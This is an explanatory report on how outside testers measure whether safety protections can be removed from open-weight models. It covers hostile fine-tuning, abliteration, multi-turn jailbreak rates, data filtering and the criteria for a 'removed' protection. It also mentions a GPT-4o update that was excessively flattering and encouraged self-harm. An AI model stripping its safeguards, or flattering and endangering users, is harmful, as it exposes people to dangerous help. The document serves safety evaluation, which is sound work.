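# Independent testing of whether safety protections can be removed from open-weight AI models

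## Open weights, safety protections and the question testers ask

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Developers usually give such a model safety protections (often called safeguards or guardrails), which are anything built into or around it to stop it giving harmful help. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and the changed model may no longer refuse anything. Researchers outside the companies therefore alter released models and record what the altered versions will answer.

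A language model turns a request into an answer through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers those operations use. In the 2026 NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News compared them to a machine's knobs and dials. Training sets their values, and it stores what the model learns about grammar and chemistry in the same file as its habit of refusing, so anyone with access to the file has access to all of it.

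People often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that most releases leave out the training data and training software. Testers can alter such a model freely but cannot inspect the data or software used to train it.

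### What a developer gives up

A closed-weight model stays with its developer, and customers normally reach it through an online service. The developer can watch for misuse, block requests, close accounts and replace the model. Publishing the weights ends that control. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using the copies they already have.

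A corrected version of a model likewise helps only if the people running the old one choose to switch. The developer also may not learn of misuse, because a downloaded copy can run on a private computer with no internet connection. Developers can embed identifying marks in a model so that investigators can trace models derived from it, but Tse and colleagues judge these marks harder to maintain once the weights are public.

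Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own data, and this can override its protections too. But the company still holds the model and can withdraw the service.

### Where a protection sits

A system-level protection is one that the host runs around the model, such as a filter that checks requests or answers. The user of a closed model cannot switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside the weights, and a responsible host may well run it, but anyone with a private copy can leave it out. Microsoft and NVIDIA made the same point to corporate users in a joint paper. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), which reported on the paper, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". The two companies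 add that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, because an organisation can put its own controls around the model.

A model-level protection is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. Someone who sends requests to a company's online service tests the model and the host's filters together, while someone who downloads the weights and runs them without filters tests only the model-level protections. The same model can therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second, and both results can be correct.

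The most familiar model-level protection is trained refusal. After the main training, the developer trains the model further until it declines harmful requests, but the information needed to answer them may still be in the weights. Tampering can remove the refusals and expose whatever information remains. Alternatively, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data at the start, so that the model never acquires the knowledge and an attacker would have to supply it.

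The evidence so far favours filtering, with some large exceptions. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, have consistently been enough to undo the leading methods of safety training and "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Inventors of new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other people attack those defences, the most that Casper and colleagues know of any defence withstanding is several hundred steps. Examples and steps are different units, but the pattern is a good reason not to treat a developer's own durability figure as final.

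Models trained on filtered data have resisted tampering for much longer, for thousands of training steps in some studies. (O'Brien led one of the main filtering studies, so the review partly assesses its authors' own work.) However, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when experimenters included a relevant textbook or paper in the request. Filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also hard to see how filtering could separate attack from defence in computer security, because both use the same skills. Outsiders struggle to compare these results because developers' documentation often omits how much data they filtered.

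### Tampering, on purpose and by accident

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states in a way that can weaken its protections. Researchers have studied fine-tuning the most. Other kinds include merging two models, compressing a model, cutting parts out of it, editing particular weights and steering its internal signals while it runs. Abliteration is tampering that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse, and thousands of abliterated models are available online.

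A company might also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, by fine-tuning it on customer records or compressing it to fit cheaper hardware. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, widely used training datasets had this effect. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while its performance on tasks stays intact. The change is easy to miss, because a company has little reason to check the refusals of a model that still does its job well.

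Testers need to distinguish deliberate removal of protections from accidental damage, because the two call for different experiments. A tester measuring how often ordinary customisation damages protections should imitate what ordinary users do, while one testing whether a protection can withstand an attacker has to try hard to break it. A model that keeps its refusals after harmless fine-tuning may still fail at once against someone trying to remove them.

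A third party may also have altered the file before the tester downloaded it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a cryptographic signature first, arguing that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A tester who skips that check may blame a developer for someone else's changes.

### Why removability matters, and why people still want open weights

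The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that people can then misuse the altered models without oversight. It acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and is concerned about the few who are highly motivated. Tse and colleagues add that these few matter more because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version for people without that skill to download.

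The harm from removing a model's protections depends on what the model can do. Altered image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. For text models, the main worries are weapons and computer attacks, where capability matters more. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. Rambhatla, who directs a machine-learning laboratory at Waterloo, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the consequences of removing safety features grow as models become more powerful. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that removing protections increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

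There are two counterarguments. First, the largest models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that, for now, the risk from tampering with them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Second, what matters is the added risk, so removing a model's protections changes little if the altered model offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept both points, but note that most evaluations still don't compare altered models with existing tools, as the second point requires.

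Openness also has substantial benefits, including the testing itself. Outsiders can alter a model and publish what they find only because they have the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open-weight systems with greater transparency, wider outside testing and less market concentration. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its report on open models that these models let people use AI without handing their data to another company. Open weights also make it easier to adapt a model to languages that commercial developers neglect, and some research into how models work internally requires open weights.

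Industry put this case to US policymakers in an open letter of July 24, 2026, published on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong answer because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because reliance on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. Microsoft put the number above 270 by August 3, so press figures vary by date.

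Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Cui Bono*, a newsletter article on the exchange, observes that Amodei's proposals fit Anthropic's commercial position and that the companies supplying AI infrastructure gain when customers run models themselves. These interests are a reason to read both sides with some care. Both want more testing, but Amodei would make it compulsory, while the signatories want the government to invest in evaluation frameworks and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

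Developers of open-weight models have published little evidence of this kind. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model (one with capabilities near the best available) whose developer reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release. For other models, the public has to rely largely on outside testers.

### Red-team exercises, benchmarks and audits

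Those outsiders do several different kinds of testing under similar names. In a red-team exercise, testers look for failures by acting as attackers and trying whatever they think might work. One success shows that the protection can fail, but finding nothing shows only that these testers did not find a way to defeat it with the time and computing power they had.

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores them the same way. Its results can therefore be compared across models in a way that red-team results can't, since a red team may have tried harder on one model than on another. But a benchmark covers only the attacks its designers included, and Casper and colleagues worry that a developer could pass a narrow one with superficial protections. They find no existing framework that covers the full range of tampering.

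An audit assesses a model against a stated criterion and reports whether the model met it. Tse and colleagues argue that audits of open-weight models require full access to the weights and internal states. That access is easy to get for these models, but the criterion is harder to establish because, as they also note, nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. An outside auditor would currently have to choose one.

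Press reports and testers often use these words interchangeably, or use "test" and "evaluation" for all of them. NPR, for example, wrote that the security company Alice had done "red-teaming and safety evaluation" for developers, a phrase that could cover almost any of this work. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that its researchers built a "testing tool", worked with experts at the non-profit FAR.AI to test 21 popular open-weight models, and found that the safeguards "could all be defeated". If every model faced the same fixed set of attacks, the results can also be used to rank the 21. If the team kept trying new attacks until each model failed, the results show that all of them can fail but give little basis for ranking them. "Defeated" also needs a definition, because a protection can weaken considerably before it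 is gone.

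## What counts as a removed protection

Testers need a rule for deciding whether they have removed a model's protection. Under the loosest rule, the protection counts as removed if the model refuses less often than before. Stricter rules also depend on how the model responds instead of refusing, and on whether the tampering damaged it. Two testers who apply different rules can therefore agree on every measurement of an altered model and still disagree about whether its protection is gone.

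### Five criteria, from loosest to strictest

The minimum standard for a removed protection is that the model refuses less. The tester puts the same harmful requests to the altered model and to its baseline (the released model before tampering) and counts the refusals. If the count falls, the tester can claim only that tampering weakened the protection, because the altered model may still refuse most requests. Its other answers may not be harmful either, since a model can also ramble or change the subject. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that, among the answers from abliterated models that one automated grader, WildGuard, did not label as refusals, a second grader judged only 75.1% harmful and WildGuard itself judged only 55.8% harmful.

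A stricter criterion requires the altered model to comply with nearly all harmful requests. Testers measure this with the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, and they have to choose a threshold, such as 90%. A model above the threshold rarely refuses, at least for the kinds of request in the test. But this criterion doesn't compare the model with its original version, so a model that rarely refused before it was altered also passes.

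Some testers also require the answers to be specific and usable. This lets them claim that the altered model gives detailed instructions, which a count of refusals cannot establish. Results from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind the University of Waterloo's announcement about 21 models, show the difference. After malicious tampering, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, averaged 0.76 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two models refused at almost the same rate, so the small one scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing, not because its protection was stronger.

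A tester can also require the altered model to keep its general ability. Capability retention is the share of its baseline score on ordinary tasks that the altered model keeps. A model that complies with requests may still be broken, so a tester needs this check to claim that the model works without its protection.

The most demanding criterion is that the model's dangerous capability rises. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measure this rise as the "safety gap", the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the released model and the same model without its safeguards. They define these capabilities as the capacity to answer harmful requests with accurate, actionable instructions. A tester who finds a large gap can claim that the protection was blocking real ability that users of the altered model can now use.

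This order is only approximate. A model that goes from refusing almost every request to refusing two-thirds of them has a positive safety gap, although it is still far from complying with all of them.

### A rule with two numbers

Several of these criteria fit one general form. Suppose that a model's compliance rate goes from $c_0$ before tampering to $c_1$ afterwards, and its score on ordinary tasks goes from $k_0$ to $k_1$. The protection counts as removed if

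$$c_1 - c_0 \ge d \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k_0 - k_1}{k_0} \le e$$

Here $d$ is the smallest rise in compliance that counts, in percentage points, and $e$ is the largest share of its ability that the model may lose. If $e$ is 10%, a model's ability score may fall from 60% to 54%. Setting $e$ to 100% removes the ability requirement, and if any rise above zero also counts, the result is the loosest criterion again.

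Hossain and colleagues use a rule of this kind but set only one of its numbers. They consider a model successfully tampered with if it complies with more unsafe requests while largely keeping its general capabilities. To apply this, they discard any alteration that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its baseline, and keep the most harmful of the rest. So $e$ is 10%, but they set no minimum rise in compliance, and an increase of one point would meet their definition. This made little difference to their own results, because every model they tested had a worst-case score above 0.74. It would matter more to someone using the definition to test a better-protected model, whose compliance might rise by only a few points.

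The 10% cap on lost ability is also a judgement. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may not need to preserve ability to succeed, and they adopt the cap partly to avoid simply maximizing the harmfulness score. When they allowed a 20% loss instead, they found more harmful alterations, especially of two of the smaller models. The cap is also fairly tight for a test of 560 questions. An unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's models, answers about 45% of them correctly. A 10% relative loss is about 25 questions, so a borderline alteration could pass or fail by chance.

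The choice of abilities to test also matters. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% after tampering, scores on four other tests (of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding) usually fell by at least as much. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no relationship to MMLU-Pro scores. An altered model that stays within the cap has kept its general knowledge, but a tester worried about biological weapons would want to test its biology skills separately.

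### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Altered models A, B and C come from a baseline that complied with 4% of harmful requests and scored 60% on capability. Model D comes from a different baseline that complied with 64% of harmful requests, and its capability score is 60% both before and after alteration. The tester sets $d$ at 50 points and $e$ at 10%.

| Invented model | Compliance | Capability | Rise in compliance | Relative capability loss | Rough safety gap |
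|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% → 92% | 60% → 58% | 88 points | 3% | 0.51 |
| B | 4% → 95% | 60% → 20% | 91 points | 67% | 0.17 |
| C | 4% → 35% | 60% → 60% | 31 points | 0% | 0.19 |
| D | 64% → 90% | 60% → 60% | 26 points | 0% | 0.16 |

The criteria then give these verdicts:

| Is the protection removed? | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complies with at least 90% of requests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
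| Gives specific, usable answers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rises by 50 points, loses at most 10% of ability | Yes | No | No | No |
| TamperBench's rule (any rise, same cap) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a positive safety gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only A meets every rule that can be checked from the figures. Whether the answers are usable can only be judged by reading them, although B's probably are not, since B has lost two-thirds of its ability. C is still partly protected, so "weakened" describes it better than "removed".

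D could never have met the 50-point rule, because it refused only 36% of requests at baseline. A tester can avoid this fault in the rule by reporting the share of baseline refusals that disappeared. D's refusal rate fell to 10%, so 72% of its refusals disappeared, compared with 92% for A and 32% for C. By this measure, D is much closer to A than to C. The tester should still report that D's protection was weak at baseline, which is arguably the more important finding.

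The rough safety gap in the last column is the altered model's compliance times its capability, minus the same product for the baseline. For A, this is (0.92 × 0.58) − (0.04 × 0.60), or about 0.51. If the capability score reflects a model's knowledge of the subject, the product estimates how often the model will both answer a harmful request and answer it correctly. This estimate assumes that whether the model complies with a request is independent of whether its answer would be correct. For C, the product is 21%, but the actual share of harmful requests answered correctly could range from 0%, if C complied only with questions it would get wrong, to 35%, if it complied only with questions it would get right. The assumption matters much less for A, where the possible range is only 50% to 58%, because A answers nearly every request.

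B, C and D also have almost the same gap, but for different reasons: B is damaged, C still refuses most requests, and D had little protection to lose. A reader who saw only the gap could not tell them apart. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly criticises attack success rates for combining how far a model complied, how severe its answer was, what resources the attack took and how much the result depended on the set-up. The paper recommends reporting these separately.

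A tester could also ignore the baseline and set fixed thresholds for the final scores. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, illustrates this for closed models with thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and calls both arbitrary. Of the invented models, A would not count as having had its protections removed, because it scores only 58% for capability, even though it complies with almost everything. C would count, despite still refusing about two-thirds of requests.

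### Where the rules run into trouble

Real models can look like B. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the alteration of Qwen3-8B that maximised harmfulness, regardless of how much capability the model lost, fine-tuning cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Guessing would earn about 10%, because the questions have ten options. A tester who measured only harmfulness would call this a complete success, but the altered model could not give an attacker much reliable help, and the cap excludes it. Hossain and colleagues also found an alteration that stayed within the cap and still scored 0.89 for harmfulness. The cap therefore changed which altered model they reported, but not the conclusion that someone could remove Qwen3-8B's protection.

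A defence can also reduce a model's ability before any attack takes place. TAR is a training method meant to make refusals survive tampering, and the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that its inventors released holds up somewhat better than the ordinary one. But before tampering it scores about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of this gap is superficial, because the model often fails to give its answer as a letter, and more lenient grading raises its score to 24%. The rest is a real loss of ability. A tester who uses the TAR version as the baseline will measure losses from an already reduced score, and may mistake some of the lost ability for good protection.

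A steady capability score also doesn't show that a tampered model is the same model without refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions across 10,800 decisions, using a task that the original models never refused, so any difference was a side effect. Abliteration made one model less confident in its decisions and the other more confident, and a loss of instruction-following ability did not explain the changes.

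Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral, is the real counterpart of D. It scored 0.64 for harmfulness before Hossain and colleagues tampered with it and 0.90 after their most effective alteration. These scores average how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were, so 0.64 does not mean that the model complied with 64% of requests. Any increase counts as successful tampering under their definition, but "removed its protection" overstates what happened. When the researchers read ten of the untampered model's answers, they found no refusals. They attribute its high final score partly to its weak safety before tampering.

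A low starting score also doesn't prove that a model is protected. Mistral-7B-Base, the version without the training that makes a model follow instructions, scored only 0.31 before tampering. In a sample of ten answers, it refused once and gave four incoherent replies. A tester who took the 0.31 as evidence of a safety protection could wrongly conclude that the attack had removed one, when the low score was mostly due to incompetence.

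Refusal rates can't show whether a protection has been removed when the protection consists of missing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with documents about dual-use biology filtered out, and trained another on unfiltered text for comparison. A filtered model may answer every question about a pathogen without giving any useful information. Its compliance rate could be 100% both before and after tampering, whether or not the attacker restored the missing knowledge. For such a model, the protection counts as removed when the knowledge returns, and the unfiltered model provides a reference point for how much knowledge the filtering kept out. The two-number rule still works if the tester measures the rise in dangerous knowledge instead of the rise in compliance.

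The filtered models held up well on this measure. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text related to biological threats, and report that the models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences. They do not claim that this is enough, and point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They suggest that an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The result therefore applies only to this amount of training on this text, and a richer or more patient attacker might get further.

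Multiple-choice tests can mismeasure what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that relate to weapons but are harmless in themselves, and found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. Even with these changes, scores often rose when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at picking up cues in the tests. If a filtered model's score rises after tampering, testers should rule out this explanation before concluding that the model's knowledge has returned.

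If a filtered model answers using a scientific paper included in the request, its protection has not been removed, because nobody changed the weights and the knowledge came from the paper. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find dangerous information for a model, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may not add much.

A filter that runs on a host's servers is not part of the model's weights, so a tester who downloads the weights has not removed it. If the tester compares the hosted service with an altered copy on a private computer, the copy may comply with many more requests even if the alteration did nothing, because only the hosted service has the filter. A fair comparison uses the downloaded model before and after the alteration.

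### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI built their toolkit to measure the most demanding criterion. Ideally, they would have asked models realistic, high-risk questions and compared the responses with experts' answers. As far as they know, no such test exists, and publishing one could be dangerous, so they instead measure models' willingness and knowledge separately and multiply the results.

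To measure willingness, they wrote open-ended harmful questions with the help of a language model (283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyber attacks) and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied. To measure knowledge, they used the nearly 4,000 questions in WMDP. A model could refuse some of these too, so to keep refusals out of the knowledge score, the toolkit ignores the model's written answer and uses the option it rates as most probable. A third measure covers the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions.

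The willingness and knowledge scores come from different questions, which makes multiplying them somewhat questionable. The paper describes generating new biology questions from a list of topics, so the two scores may not concern the same facts. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account by the same four researchers, instead describes the biology questions as WMDP questions reworded into open-ended form, which would at least mean that both scores concern the same facts.

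The researchers used two methods, fine-tuning and abliteration, to remove protections from models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The table gives their biology results for fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples. The products and gaps are calculated from their published scores, so the last digits do not always match.

| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Knowledge before → after | Compliance before → after | Product before → after | Safety gap |
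|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 |
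| Qwen2.5, 7 | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 |

Knowledge barely changes in any model except the smallest, so the developers' safety training had not removed it. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless data containing only safe responses, many of them refusals. Afterward, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with the biology requests rose from 0% to 86%.

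Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. This is true over the whole size range, but the reasons differ between the Llama and Qwen models. Among the Llama models, the altered version becomes more dangerous at every step up in size, and the gap dips at 70 billion parameters only because that baseline already complied with 18% of requests. Among the Qwen models, the gap grows from 0.03 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.60 at 72 billion, and more than half of that growth comes from the larger baseline refusing more. A developer who improves a model's refusals without making them harder to remove will therefore widen its safety gap, even though the altered model is no more dangerous than before. For this reason, the altered model's own score matters as well as the gap when assessing the risk of misuse.

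The smallest Qwen model complied with about three-quarters of the harmful requests before any tampering, so it had very little protection to remove. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples made it comply less and slightly reduced its knowledge, which gave it a negative gap. The researchers could not abliterate it successfully either. These results make it look like the most resistant model in the study, but the fine-tuning probably just made it worse.

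Whether an altered model meets the requirement to keep its ability can depend on the test. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still scored 73% on the multiple-choice biology questions, but the quality of its written trivia answers fell from 93% to 70%, a relative loss of 25%. Under a 10% cap on relative loss, this model passes the biology test but fails the trivia test. The abliterated version scored 74% on biology and 92% on trivia, and passes both.

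The study covers only two model families, and neither has protections designed to resist tampering, so the pattern may not hold for models that do.

### Willingness, accuracy and help to an attacker

Removing a model's refusals can make it more willing to answer without making its answers more accurate. *Willing but Unable* (2026) asked coding models to put security flaws into software and found that removing refusals gave access only to skill the models already had. A model with 14 billion parameters refused every request in one of the two test sets, and abliteration raised its success rate there by about 97 percentage points. A model with 3 billion parameters had refused at most 7% of requests, so abliteration changed almost nothing, and the smaller model still did worse than the larger abliterated models.

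The paper describes willingness as either on or off, and ability as growing steadily with model size. The results of Dombrowski and colleagues fit this description less well. Their abliterated Llama models complied with 67% of biology requests at 1 billion parameters, 85% at 3 billion and 98% at 8 billion. Larger models may really become more willing after abliteration. But the grader's scores also depend on how specific and convincing an answer is, so the small models may have scored lower because their answers were poor. If so, the compliance rate already includes some ability, and multiplying it by a knowledge score counts that ability twice.

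Guessing, by contrast, raises the product. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that complied with every request but guessed every answer would still get about a quarter right and earn a product of about 0.25. This inflates the products of small models in particular. The products are useful for comparing models on the same test, but 0.68 does not mean that a model gives dangerous and correct help 68% of the time.

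Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will overstate the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones they use to test its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues warn that WMDP tests factual knowledge, whereas causing harm may also require a model to interpret images or use tools. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

High compliance and knowledge scores show that an altered model complies with harmful requests and can answer knowledge questions correctly, but they don't establish that it helps attackers. To test that, a tester would have to give people a realistic but safe task and compare the results of those who use the altered model with the results of those who have only the tools already available.

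## Who counts as an independent tester

Anyone with enough computing power can run any of these tests, including the model's developer, a customer, a competitor or a stranger, so readers will want to know whether the tester had a reason to prefer one result. The usual labels classify testers by their ties to the developer. First-party testers are developers testing their own models. Second-party testers have a direct tie to the developer, for example as contractors or customers. Third-party testers have no such tie.

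In practice, people use "third party" more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to outside firms paid by the company they audit, although it sets conditions on the payment. It excludes a company's internal audit department, even one that works separately from the product teams. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI developers, also counts "methodology reviews" as third-party assessments. In these reviews, outsiders examine how a developer ran its test and may not test the model themselves. Readers therefore can't tell from the label who paid or whether the outsider tested anything.

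### Four questions about independence

A tester's independence depends on who pays the tester, who chooses the model and the test, who can block publication, and what the tester sells or stands to gain. A tester can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

Brundage and colleagues consider it insufficient to make an auditor's pay independent of the result, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but AI auditors might struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few leading developers. Charitable funding avoids dependence on clients, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable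 and too small. The article proposes that developers pay into a common fund. The money would still come from the industry, but no single developer would pay for its own assessment.

A tester's independence can depend as much on who controls the test as on who pays for it. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, decide what counts as success, and be free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. But a tester with complete freedom can still mislead, for example by testing ten models and reporting only the three that failed.

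A developer can usually block publication only if the tester has signed a contract that allows it. Brundage and colleagues support giving the developer a chance to correct factual errors, with its objections on record, which is different from giving it a veto.

Testers can have a stake in the result beyond shares and fees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. But academics also gain from publishing striking papers, and campaigners from finding evidence for their cause. The paper has authors from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products, and both organisations could benefit if audits became more common. It lists these affiliations on its first page, so readers can take them into account.

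### Security companies, universities, governments and newsrooms

The table gives typical answers for four kinds of tester working on a model they have downloaded. Individual testers may differ.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the model and test | Who could block publication | What the tester may gain | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security company | Its customers, sometimes including developers | The company | Its own management, or a client under contract | Sales of testing and protection | Practice in attacking systems, and ready-made tools |
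| University or non-profit | Grants, donors, sometimes industry | The researchers | Usually nobody, unless they signed an agreement | Papers, grants, support for a cause | Published methods that others can criticise |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute or its ministers | The government | National advantage, support for policy | Access to specialists and secret threat information |
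| Newsroom | Readers, advertisers, owners | Editors, often with a technical partner | Its editors and lawyers | Readers and prestige | Freedom to publish, and practice in questioning companies |

Cisco had a commercial interest in the results of its study *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models with AI Validation, a Cisco product. They report that attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. They recommend that organisations adopt "advanced AI security solutions", which Cisco sells, and state in their disclaimer that one purpose of the findings is to show the value of such products.

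A company that sells protection benefits if the danger looks large. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but a reader might check its headline claims against the detailed results. Chang and colleagues say that attacks over several messages worked 2 to 10 times as often as single requests, but their own figures range from about 1.7 times (Google's Gemma) to 8.5 times (Microsoft's Phi-4). The exaggeration is modest and doesn't change the main finding that the average success rate rose from 13% to 64%.

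The Cisco researchers' explanations are weaker than their measurements. They suggest that Gemma resisted long conversations best because Google emphasises safety, but they tested a version with only 1 billion parameters, by far the smallest model in the study. It may have produced fewer harmful answers partly because it was less capable. They also say their results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b closely match OpenAI's own. That is roughly true for single requests, where Cisco's attacks succeeded 6% of the time and OpenAI's between 2% and 4%, but Cisco's longer attacks succeeded 40% of the time.

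Cisco left the weights unchanged, so its study provides no evidence about whether tampering can remove the protections. A security company can also have conflicting interests. Alice, which tested open-weight models in 2026, has worked for AI developers, according to NPR. Finding alarming failures could attract customers, but Alice could lose business if the findings embarrass a client.

Universities and non-profits usually have less to sell, and they more often publish enough detail for others to find their mistakes. But a team that designs a benchmark wants other people to use it, and a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result. Some also sign confidentiality agreements to see a developer's unpublished work, which limits how freely they can discuss it.

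Governments can pay for tests that no customer wants and consult weapons specialists whose knowledge is secret. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in models before release, and that developers then fixed them. But governments also want their own industries to succeed, and CAISI has assessed Chinese models that compete with American ones. This is a reason to look closely at how CAISI chose its tests and comparisons, but it does not show that the results are wrong.

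Governments may also have an interest in reassuring people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, called itself a network of AI safety institutes until recently. In its guidance for outside evaluators, it presents shared evaluation methods as a way to build trust and support "confident adoption" of AI.

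A newsroom can test a model without permission and then press the developer for an explanation, but it is unlikely to employ a virologist who can tell whether an answer would work. If a security company supplies the altered model or judges the answers, the company's commercial interest matters as much as the newsroom's.

All these interests are less of a problem when a model's weights are open, because a tester who suspects that Cisco or CAISI treated the model unfairly can download it and repeat the test.

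### OpenAI's test of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. All five authors were at OpenAI. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

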